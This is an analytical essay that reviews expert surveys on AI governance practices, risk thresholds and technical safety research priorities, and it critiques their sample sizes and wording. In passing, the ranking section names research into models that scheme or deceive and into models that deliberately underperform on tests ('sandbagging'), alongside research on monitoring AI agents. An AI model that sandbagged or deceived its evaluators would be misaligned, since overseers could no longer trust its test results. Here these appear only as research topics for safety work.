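None of the percentages measures the size of an effect. Someone who expects audits to cut a risk by a tenth and someone who expects them to halve it could both choose "strongly agree". Asking for probabilities is one way to learn more. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate one CBRN risk, a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical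 abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Participants also forecast how safeguards would change the risk. These forecasts may be wrong, but later events can provide evidence against them, and policymakers can compare them with a safeguard's cost.

### What respondents picked when they could have only ten

After rating the 27 measures separately, each respondent chose the ten they thought would together best reduce systemic risk. Unlike the ratings, this forced them to leave out 17 measures. If everyone had picked at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists (10 of 27).

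Third-party audits ranked higher by number of selections than by average rating, moving into first place with almost two thirds of respondents picking them. Whistleblower protections rose from seventh to third, and prohibiting high-stakes applications rose the most, from 24th of 27 to sixth.

Access for outside researchers ranked lower in the selections than in the average ratings. Advanced access, which might let researchers inspect a model's internal workings, fell from fourth to 14th, and basic access fell from sixth to 15th. Experts selected both at rates close to the 37% that random picking would produce.

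Uuk and colleagues suggest that a ban on high-stakes uses may work better alongside other measures. The survey's wording is another possible explanation. It described the ban as requiring know-your-customer procedures, which check who is using a model, so anyone who chose the ban got those checks without using a second pick. It also described audits as including technical access to the model for outsiders, so some respondents may have thought that separate access for researchers added little. Uuk and colleagues also warn that the survey was complex and that some of the movement may reflect inconsistent answers.

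To answer the top-ten question, respondents also had to weigh the four risks against each other. Capability restrictions were in 41% of the lists despite their poor rating on bias, perhaps because many respondents gave more weight to catastrophic misuse than to discrimination.

For this exercise, the paper breaks the answers down by field, and the differences are large. Seventeen of the 29 AI safety experts chose staged release, compared with only 14 of the 47 others. Just 2 of the AI safety experts chose risk assessments before training, compared with 24 of the others, so the overall figure of 34% for these assessments doesn't represent either group. The gap on risk assessments is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for comparisons on all 27 measures.

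This may be because assessments before training depend on forecasting a model's capabilities, and several respondents wrote that current methods cannot do this reliably. AI safety experts may know more about those methods, or the other experts may know more about the value of planning ahead in their own fields.

The experts also split over reporting. Of the 29 AI safety experts, 20 put incident reports in their top ten, compared with only 3 of the 13 experts on democratic processes. Nine of those 13 chose whistleblower protections. The groups are so small that inviting a few different people could have changed the result, but the pattern is a reason to be careful about saying "experts agree" when the experts come from five fields.

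Uuk and colleagues combined the ratings and selections to choose eight priorities: third-party audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, risk assessments before deployment, risk-focused governance, intolerable-risk thresholds, filtering, and outside review of testing. Each appeared in more than 40% of the experts' top-ten lists and had majority agreement for every risk. The same was true of two measures the team left out, staged release and devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety. Each of these got 31 picks, one fewer than filtering, so the list's cutoff is close to arbitrary, though its top entries are fairly secure.

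### The reasons respondents gave

The respondents' comments ran to about 120 pages. The team analysed them by hand and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to help find patterns and shorten summaries.

Supporters of incident reporting often compared it with aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent crashes. They stressed prompt reports, clear procedures and incentives to come forward. One warned that regulators could receive more information than they could handle.

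Many respondents valued audits because outsiders might see risks that a company would overlook or play down. But they pointed out that there were no standard methods for evaluating a model, and that an audit would be of little use unless the auditors were competent and independent. One conference attendee who rated the draft list added that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail cannot go on sale.

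Respondents' main worry about pre-deployment risk assessments was who would carry them out. Several thought the assessments' value depended heavily on the assessor's independence, and some doubted that any assessor could anticipate unforeseen or fast-changing risks. The measure's high rating is therefore better evidence of support for independent assessment than of confidence in companies assessing themselves.

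### Were the measures feasible?

Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible" if science or engineering was not yet mature enough to implement it robustly. The measures most often marked this way were know-your-customer checks, at 9%, unlearning (removing specific harmful abilities from a trained model), at 8%, and sharing safety cases, at 7%. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Uuk and colleagues conclude that each measure was technically feasible in the view of at least 91% of experts.

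That conclusion is too strong because it counts everyone who did not choose "not feasible", including people who answered "I don't know". On whether unlearning would protect democracy, only 12 respondents agreed and 20 answered "I don't know", which does not mean they thought it was feasible. In their comments, experts said unlearning was too new and not robust enough, and worried that a model could recover the abilities it had lost. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility.

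The percentages also appear to be shares of ratings rather than of people. Two measures have a figure of 0.7%, which would be about half a person if it were a share of the 76 respondents, so the team seems to have pooled the answers for the four risks.

The feasibility rating for "sharing safety cases" deserves less trust than the others, since it is unclear what definition respondents had in mind. The paper's list of measures describes both this measure and "transparent governance structures" as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. That description fits transparent governance, and the draft list had used almost the same words for it, whereas the works cited beside "sharing safety cases" are about safety cases. If respondents had relied on identical descriptions, they should have found the two measures about equally feasible.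 In fact, 7% of the ratings for safety cases were "infeasible", compared with none for transparent governance. Respondents therefore either saw a different description or went by the name, and the duplicate is probably a mistake in the printed list.

A technically feasible measure can still cost too much, invade users' privacy or give large companies an advantage over small ones. Some respondents raised this last concern about risk assessments before training, which favour firms with big compliance budgets. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement on a measure's effectiveness is not necessarily support for adopting it, because the survey did not fully consider costs or wider effects. Yet they recommend that regulators mandate independent audits and robust reporting, even though respondents had not weighed the benefits of either against the costs.

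People in industry could have said more about those costs, but few took part. About 52 received an invitation (17.2% of those invited) and 6 completed the survey (7.9% of respondents). Their response rate was 12%, compared with 27% for academics and 29% for people at nonprofit organisations. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, about half of the respondents worked at AI developers. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical knowledge about implementation, including whether the measures are feasible.

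## Does the agreement survive harder questions?

Specialists largely agree on broad principles, such as letting outsiders check what developers do, but they agree less when asked about a specific method, number or automatic consequence. The best evidence comes from the 2024 survey on thresholds, in which the same people often endorsed a principle but hesitated over ways to carry it out. None of the six main surveys asked specialists whether they would still want a practice given a stated trade-off.

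### When nearly everyone agrees

The most popular practices in the 2023 survey reached an agreement ceiling, meaning that nearly everyone endorsed them and the answers no longer separated one practice from another. For example, 43 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed that developers should commission third-party audits. Some may have wanted audits far more than others did, but "strongly agree" was the highest answer on the scale.

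When mean scores are close to the maximum, one respondent can change the ranking. In the response counts that Schuett and colleagues published, the use of state-of-the-art alignment techniques tied for sixth place with a mean of 1.75. If the one person who strongly disagreed with it had strongly agreed, the mean would have risen to 1.82 and the practice would have ranked third, ahead of audits. The practices ranked third to ninth have means within 0.08 of each other, and one person out of 51 can shift a mean by that much (4/51) by moving from one end of the scale to the other.

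The ranking is more informative lower down. The bottom practice, notifying other developers before deployment, has a mean 1.46 below the top one, a gap far too large for one respondent's answers to have produced. A regulator could reasonably conclude that these specialists preferred audits to notifying other developers, but not that they preferred audits to red teaming.

### Why people might agree with everything

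Respondents to the 2023 survey may have agreed so widely because they had thought about the practices and liked them, but several features of the survey could also have raised agreement or hidden disagreement.

The first, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, is abstract wording. People can endorse the same term while picturing different things. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen gives the example of red teaming, which some people, but not all, use to mean a targeted investigation of one risk. The testers may also work inside or outside the company. The 2023 statement specified external teams, but not what they should look for or what a developer should do with their findings.

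The statements also mentioned no downsides. The public is nearly as supportive of safety measures when asked this way. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of US adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. Most respondents have presumably never read a model audit, so near-unanimous support is not in itself a sign of expert judgement.

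The statements also didn't specify when developers should act, and timing can change answers a great deal. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers rated statements about systems that might have experiences of their own. On a scale from -2 to 2, the mean was 0.79 for the statement that developers should implement safeguards "now", but only 0.16 for implementing them once such systems exist or are about to. The 0.63 difference is nearly as large as the gap between the first and 37th practices in the 2023 ranking. Leaving out the date lets people with very different timetables give the same answer, though it doesn't necessarily raise agreement.

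The published averages give little support to another suspicion, that company staff endorsed practices because their employers already followed them. Schuett and colleagues describe four of the most popular practices as already under way at several developers: risk assessment before deployment, dangerous capability evaluations, red teaming and monitoring. Mean agreement across these four was 1.84 among developer employees and 1.82 among everyone else. Choosing survey items from existing practice could still have raised agreement in both groups, since companies may adopt the cheapest and least controversial measures first.

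Finally, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In the 2023 survey, agreeing always meant supporting a safety practice. Researchers often guard against acquiescence by including statements that express the opposite view. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Two were in favour of slowing it, and one began "I oppose". The researchers reversed the scores for the third statement, turning a 6 into a 2. Someone who answered 6 to everything would therefore score (6 + 6 + 2)/3 = 4.67, much closer to the midpoint of 4.

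### The Unjournal's reviews and the authors' defence

In May 2025, The Unjournal published two reviews of the 2023 paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both reviewers rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. The summary also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second review.

According to The Unjournal's summary of the reviews, the first reviewer mainly objected that the statements captured agreement in principle and did not make respondents face the tradeoffs of real governance. The reviewer asked whether people would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The reviewer also worried that the sample contained too many people who already favoured strict safety rules.

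The second reviewer argued that agreement "could indicate a host of different things" and that the paper should have made this clearer when presenting its results. The reviewer also wanted the team to state its criteria for including practices.

The Unjournal also quotes a reviewer's criticism of one of the paper's policy conclusions. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest developers need to improve their risk management, especially how they govern risk. The reviewer could agree with the claim but found it difficult to see how it followed from the results.

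Schuett and colleagues had already answered the objection about abstract statements in the 2023 paper. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because developers, standards bodies and regulators can start with ideas that have broad support and then work out the details. They ask readers to treat the answers as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the "why", "how" and "when" still open to debate.

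This defence works for a modest use of the results. Before drafting a standard for audits, it helps to know that specialists don't reject them outright. The survey could have shown that they did, because respondents didn't support every practice. Only 42% of those who rated advance notice to other developers supported it.

But the paper also suggests that American regulators and legislators use the findings to "prioritize different policy interventions". The first reviewer's criticism is right on this point, because the survey is poor evidence for ranking measures when the leading scores are almost identical and the statements omit costs.

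However, the reviewer's question about delays isn't evidence that support would fall, because some respondents may have expected audits to cause delays and supported them anyway. On risk governance, the survey supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Respondents wanted developers to have structures such as a chief risk officer, which no developer appeared to have, but the survey did not test whether these structures would improve a company's risk management.

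### A harder question about audits

The 2023 statement on audits was that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". A harder version might read:

> A frontier developer should give the UK's AI Security Institute full access to a powerful model for three months before releasing it.

The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Full access here includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

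The three-month delay could divide people who all support audits. One might accept a delay only if competitors had to wait too. Another might think three months is too short to find rare but serious failures. A third might worry that the rule would also delay a model safer than the one it replaced.

Full access would help auditors look for abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use, but it could give thieves another place to steal the weights from. In the 2023 survey, 37 of the 38 people who rated protection against espionage supported it. Many supporters of audits would therefore have to weigh two practices they favor against each other, which they didn't have to do in the original survey.

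In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues asked who should verify whether an AI system exceeds a threshold. Mean agreement was 1.28 for accredited third parties, 0.89 for state actors and 0.79 for the companies themselves, but only 0.46 for third-party auditors described as "unaccredited or accredited". The 2023 statement did not mention accreditation, so some supporters may have had in mind auditors that others would reject.

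Modest objections to each detail can add up to a large loss of support. Suppose 98% of specialists support the general statement, and a fifth of those supporters object to each of the three details. If the same people object every time, 78% still support the full proposal. If the objections are independent, support falls to 50% (0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If nobody objects to more than one detail, it falls to 39%.

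Adding details can also increase support, as the higher score for accredited auditors suggests. Someone who opposed the general statement because companies might hire lenient auditors could support a version that named a public body. But only one respondent opposed audits in 2023, so there was almost no support left to gain.

### What the thresholds survey found

The thresholds survey, which ran in autumn 2024, was more specific. Its 98 statements still didn't mention costs, but many specified a method, the number of thresholds or a consequence. As few as 112 of the 166 participants responded to some of the last statements.

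The survey covered four main types of threshold:

- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A capability threshold specifies which abilities would be concerning and which safeguards would be adequate for them.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A training compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

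Participants agreed strongly on some general principles. The highest mean, 1.56, was for making thresholds verifiable by external actors. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce the required actions (1.46).

Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (-1.43) and letting companies set them for now and governments later (-1.03). This suggests that, at least in this group, a habit of agreeing cannot explain the whole pattern of agreement.

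Many principles had much more support than specific ways of applying them.

| Principle | Mean | More specific statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should rest on explicit arguments | 1.42 | Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 | Governments and AI companies should set them together | -0.03 |
| Different thresholds should use different metrics | 1.13 | Some should use training compute | 0.28 |
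| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 | There should be two tiers, for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
| Companies should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 | Exceeding one should not trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

These comparisons are more useful than comparing the 2024 averages with those from 2023, because the two surveys had different participants and subjects. In the thresholds survey, the same group received both statements in each row, though the number who answered each differed slightly.

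In the first row, participants agreed on a principle but not on how to apply it. They wanted thresholds to be justified, but none of the proposed ways of justifying risk thresholds had a mean above 0.63. Adapting thresholds from industries such as aviation scored 0.61, cost-benefit analysis scored 0.59, and using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving scored -0.02. Capability thresholds had one basis that was more popular, threat models (1.05), which describe how a model could lead to harm.

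Participants disagreed most about training compute. The statement that some thresholds should use it had the largest standard deviation in the survey, 0.97. The mean and standard deviation would be almost the same if 64% of participants had somewhat agreed and 36% had somewhat disagreed. Participants were more supportive of using compute to identify systems that need closer examination (mean 0.68), and they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (mean 1.20).

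Even here, respondents were not sharply divided. Twelve of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey had a larger standard deviation. Respondents were more hesitant about the harder 2024 questions than about the popular 2023 statements, but their answers did not show a field split into opposing camps.

The hesitation is clearest in the answers about how many thresholds there should be. In the written results, Schuett and colleagues report percentages only for neutral and "I don't know" answers:

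| Statement | Neutral | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 25.4% | 8.7% |
| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| There should be at least two tiers of training compute thresholds | 24.2% | 13.7% |

The "don't know" figures are probably too low. They match whole numbers of people out of 161 (13.7% is 22 people), but at most 120 people answered any of these statements. If 22 people answered "I don't know" about tiers of compute thresholds, they made up at least 18% of those who responded. On whether thresholds should be numerical, 32.2% of participants were neutral.

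Participants broadly agreed that companies should report breaches, but their support depended on the type of threshold and who would receive the report. Mean support for notifying the government was 1.26 if a model crossed a red line, 1.04 for a capability threshold, and 0.65 for a compute threshold. Mean support for making any breach public was 0.81.

Support for a pause also depended on the trigger. Support was 1.27 when a model crossed a red line, and 0.83 when it exceeded a capability threshold and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Participants were less sure that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses (0.50). The 2023 statement on pausing did not specify a trigger.

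Private-sector participants were more sceptical of some proposals. They tended to disagree with using compute to select systems for further scrutiny (-0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79). They also gave less support to telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). However, all ten averages the paper gives for its sector comparisons are consistent with groups of 12 private-sector participants and 33 others. If those were the group sizes, the comparison leaves out most participants, and a few different respondents could easily change the result.

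The survey may also have overstated support for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate, or for which problems, and so may have implied that thresholds were desirable. They add that asking about compute and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should focus on properties of the model. Four participants thought the fixed answer options were too restrictive for people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions. Such people could also have quit the survey early.

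The team partly addressed this by running a public consultation, in which 45 participants answered open-ended questions instead of responding to listed statements. Twenty-five of them called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Twenty-six said compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, three thought compute was sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using it. The consultation therefore supports the survey's finding that specialists would accept compute thresholds mainly as part of a larger system. At least three people took part in both the survey and the consultation.

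### Survey designs that reveal tradeoffs

Surveys can avoid an agreement ceiling by asking about matters already in dispute. CaML, an AI alignment research group, did this in community polls designed to map where the field agrees and disagrees. But a list of controversies can make a field look more divided than it is, just as a list of popular practices can make it look more united.

Other designs can reveal priorities even among people who like every option. In best-worst scaling, respondents see a small set of options and pick the most and least important. Suppose that 20 specialists compare four practices:

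| Practice | Picked as most important | Picked as least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 9 | 2 | (9 - 2)/20 = 0.35 |
| Protection against espionage | 6 | 3 | (6 - 3)/20 = 0.15 |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 5 | (3 - 5)/20 = -0.10 |
| Staged release | 2 | 10 | (2 - 10)/20 = -0.40 |

On a Likert scale, all 20 people might have strongly agreed with all four practices. Here the scores must add up to zero, so one practice can rise only if another falls. The disadvantage is that a low score doesn't mean people oppose a practice. They may think staged release is an excellent idea and still rank it below the other three.

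A simpler, related design offers two options at a time. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) used it with 1,789 American adults, who chose between five values for AI, including safety and honesty. Participants saw each of the ten possible pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. Among the 1,649 people kept in the analysis, the two choices matched about 79% of the time. People took nine seconds longer on pairs where their two choices differed, which suggests that they found the decision hard rather than that they were careless. A rating scale that lets people give two items the same top score would not show how close such a choice was.

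Budget allocation measures how strongly people prefer one option to another, but one enthusiast can dominate a small group's average. Suppose two specialists each divide $100 million among the four practices above. One gives $25 million to each practice, and the other gives $85 million to protection against espionage and $5 million to each of the rest. Protection against espionage then averages $55 million and the others $15 million each, although only one specialist favoured it. Respondents also need to know roughly what each practice costs, since the same sum might pay for many audits but only a small part of a secure data centre.

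*AI Security Priorities* (2026) took costs into account in an exercise with more than 20 specialists. After preliminary interviews, 14 people from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop to refine and score possible priorities. Another seven experts judged how difficult each would be to implement. The organisers combined these judgements into a measure of cost-effectiveness and selected the top priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness. This is closer to a real funding decision than the 2023 survey was. But the importance scores were averages of separate ratings, so the tradeoffs came partly from the organisers' calculation rather than from participants choosing one priority over another.

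Conjoint choice is the best fit for the first Unjournal reviewer's question about delays. Respondents choose between two packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants compared two hiring systems in each of eight rounds. The systems varied at random in six ways, including whether an independent bias audit was available and whether a human made the final decision. The researchers could therefore estimate the average effect of an audit on a system's chance of being chosen.

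A similar survey of AI safety specialists could vary the length of an audit, the auditor's access to the model and the auditor's identity. If each extra month of delay lowered a proposal's chance of selection by 5 percentage points and full access raised it by 10, respondents would be treating full access as worth about two months of delay.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) show how much this kind of question can add. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 members of the public in seven countries about hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Participants rated each proposal from 1 to 7 and chose between pairs.

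People's priorities were clearer from their choices between proposals than from their ratings. On average, even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of 4, which on its own could have suggested that people were happy with almost any form of regulation. But prioritizing safety over innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. In their choices, people in China, Germany, the UK and the US also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

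A conjoint survey of specialists would have far fewer respondents. If 51 people each made eight choices, the survey would yield 408 choices. Even if every choice were independent, chance could easily move the estimated effect of a two-option feature by about 7 percentage points in either direction. A survey of that size could probably detect a preference as strong as the public's 12-point preference for safety, but would probably miss one as small as the roughly 3-point preference for governments over companies.

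## Which technical safety research do specialists put first?

Specialists who rate technical safety research tend to put testing and monitoring AI models near the top and abstract theory near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues found this pattern in their 2025 survey, and the technology company AE Studio had found a similar one a year earlier. This overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of any single research area, because many rankings depend on three or four people's answers. Funders also can't tell from a high rating where extra money would do the most good, since a promising field may already have plenty of people working on it.

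### The 2025 ranking

The contributors to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) settled research priorities at a conference, while O'Brien and colleagues collected individual ratings. Each of their 53 respondents chose one or more of 20 categories based on their expertise and rated the research areas in those categories. They made 546 assessments in total, about ten per person and five per area.

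An area's promise score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. Importance means how much solving the area's core problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability means whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
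| 2 | Evaluations for CBRN risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models scheme, persuade or deceive | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Evaluations of groups of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
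| 8 | Security of groups of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of these areas would help people find out what a model can do before it causes harm. Researchers in the top-ranked area try to predict when larger models will gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Those in the sixth-ranked area look for abilities that ordinary tests miss, sometimes because a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could ("sandbagging").

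Some respondents had reservations about the popular areas. One worried that forecasting new abilities would also help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) overlap with tools for surveillance, and wanted funders to support monitoring outside direct government control. Another concern was that researchers looking for hidden abilities may find only the ones they already suspect.

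Theoretical research ranked much lower. The four areas on why deep learning works came 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. Six areas on provable safety, such as mathematical proof that a system meets a safety requirement, ranked between 45th and 72nd. Theoretical work often takes longer than two years, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts slow research at a disadvantage. That doesn't fully explain the low rankings, because the importance question had no time limit and these ten areas averaged between 2.00 and 3.92 on it, below every area in the top ten.

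Specialists disagreed most about one of the provable-safety areas, designing AI systems so that their safety can be proved. The 12 raters gave it an average importance of 3.92 on a five-point scale, but their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so some evidently considered this research vital and others nearly useless.

### Important problems that $10 million would not solve

Researchers in access control develop ways to limit who and what can reach a model's weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the area tied for third in importance, with a score of 4.75. But its tractability score was only 2.75, so its promise score of 13.06 put it 44th overall.

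Supply-chain integrity had a similar result, scoring 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability and ranking 41st. This work aims to ensure that nobody has tampered with the hardware or code that developers use to build and run a model. The team lists nine areas that respondents considered important but hard, and six of them concern cybersecurity or secure hardware.

A foundation with $10 million might reasonably avoid these areas, but the survey didn't cover what larger sums would achieve, so a government with $1 billion can't draw the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend longer, more expensive programmes for security and smaller grants for evaluations. This is a sensible reading of the low tractability scores, but some respondents may have given a low score because they thought no amount of money would help.

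The team also recommends that funders support "scalable oversight tools" within two years, citing their high promise, but this fits the survey results less well. The survey used "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, such as having two models debate while a person judges. Debate ranked highest of the category's five areas, at 32nd. The team may have been thinking of agent monitoring, which ranked fourth but is a different kind of research.

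### How much one answer can change

Three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, and all three gave it a 5. Four people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25, so its promise score was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score 18.4, which would have put it in sixth place.

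The same change affects the score much less where more people answered. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities. If one of them had lowered an importance rating from 5 to 3, the promise score would have dropped by about 0.5, from 18.59 to 18.06, rather than by 2.8.

The areas in second, third and fifth place all belong to the category on evaluations for specific domains, and each had three or four raters. Since respondents chose whole categories, probably only about four people determined all three results.

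Only 18 of the 76 ranked areas had at least nine ratings on both questions. Among these, agent monitoring ranks first, followed by detecting hidden abilities and improving evaluation methods and metrics. Six of the top seven concern evaluation or monitoring, and the six areas on provable safety all fall in the lower half. The general preference for evaluation over theory therefore holds without the areas that had very few raters.

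The team left 29 of the original 105 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These include every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The omitted areas include tests of how well AI can automate AI research, and research on auditing mechanisms, even though third-party audits were among the most popular practices in the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Because the omissions depend on who replied, they are not evidence of how promising the research is.

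The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say that every area on it averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but safety in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, averaged 3.86 for tractability, and research on how language models reason, in 12th, averaged 3.50. The areas in 16th and 19th place meet the standard but aren't on the list. One concerns transparency and communication protocols, and the other aligning AI with the differing values of many people. The list is just the 15 areas with the highest promise scores.

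Self-interest is harder to check, because the survey encouraged people to rate the fields they knew best. It would change the ranking significantly only if some people exaggerated the promise of their own field more than others did. The three people who rated the general theory of deep learning gave its four areas average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67, so they were hardly promoting their specialty. They may have been more candid than people in other fields, in which case the ranking places their research too low.

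One of O'Brien and colleagues' main findings is that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, which they call a strong signal for funders. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the average respondent rated about ten areas, all in fields they had chosen, and most researchers would probably find at least one worthwhile project in their own field.

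### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers by posting a questionnaire on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. There was no list of invited people, so nobody can calculate a response rate. AE Studio donated $40 to a charity for each eligible respondent. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* lists respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several small nonprofit groups.

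One reader who abandoned the questionnaire commented that it was long and would mainly attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Both points have some merit, since most respondents were active researchers, but most were also under 30 and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

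Most respondents to AE Studio's survey disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before anyone built AGI, according to *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a later essay from the company. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Respondents also tended to doubt that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, which is a lower bar than solving it.

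Respondents then rated groups of research agendas by how promising they were:

1. Evaluations and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model, received the highest ratings.
2. Methods for controlling today's kinds of models came next, such as eliminating deception or editing a model's behaviour.
3. Respondents were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve the alignment problem itself.
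4. Theoretical work came last. It included provably safe designs and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people.

MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, reported a similar ranking among its applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024. This evidence is only partly independent, because many people in the two groups probably read the same forums and wanted the same jobs.

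The 2025 results suggest that interpretability's high rating in 2024 was too broad to guide funding, because specialists who called it promising might have meant any of several areas. O'Brien and colleagues ranked these areas separately, and the rankings varied widely. Testing and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while research on the foundations of interpretability came 55th. Tracing the individual features and circuits that produce a model's behaviour came 60th, and its seven raters disagreed strongly about its importance.

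### Does it help to know what colleagues think?

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the alignment community would rate each group of agendas. The predictions closely matched the actual ratings. The company concludes that researchers' general models of the field are "well-calibrated".

A well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. AE Studio compared predictions with opinions, so a good match shows only that respondents knew what other researchers liked, not that the popular agendas will work.

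The match between average predictions and average ratings may not show that individuals knew their colleagues' views. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers consider evaluations promising and 20 don't, and that each assumes everyone else agrees with them. The 80 would predict 100% support and the 20 would predict none. The average prediction would be 80%, which is correct, although every individual prediction would be wrong. To rule this out, AE Studio would need to compare each person's prediction with the community's ratings.

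But respondents sometimes expected their colleagues to disagree with them. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues would. They also predicted that the community would see alignment research as incompatible with work on more capable AI, though most respondents did not. They may have predicted the ratings of research agendas more accurately because papers, job advertisements and grants show which agendas people favor.

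To test whether researchers can identify good agendas, someone would have to record their ratings and check years later which agendas had reduced risk. That check would need to rely on more than just the same community's opinion. Counting papers would not be enough, since a popular field produces many papers whether or not it makes AI safer.

### Are unpopular approaches neglected?

AE Studio uses its results to argue for funding neglected approaches to alignment. It reasons that if the field is not on track and existing research leaves many possible approaches unexplored, people should try something new. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it had announced in an earlier post that it wanted to pursue neglected alignment agendas, and it now recruits researchers and invites funders to support that work. AE Studio was open about its enthusiasm in its 2024 report, and its argument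 deserves to be judged on its merits.

Respondents' doubts about how well existing research covers the possibilities give some reason to explore more widely. But someone could also believe the field is off track because the right approaches already exist and need more money. Or researchers might need more time, which would explain why so many respondents supported a slowdown. So the same survey result can support a larger budget for evaluations or a pause in AI development as easily as a search for new ideas. In its later essay, AE Studio used the result to argue for more alignment startups.

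The ratings of specific agendas are less favorable to AE Studio's own "neglected approaches". In 2024, the company expected these to count mostly as theory, which respondents considered the least promising group. AE Studio suggests that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because they bring quick, measurable and prestigious results. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents why they preferred an agenda. AE Studio also cautions against concluding that everyone should abandon theory.

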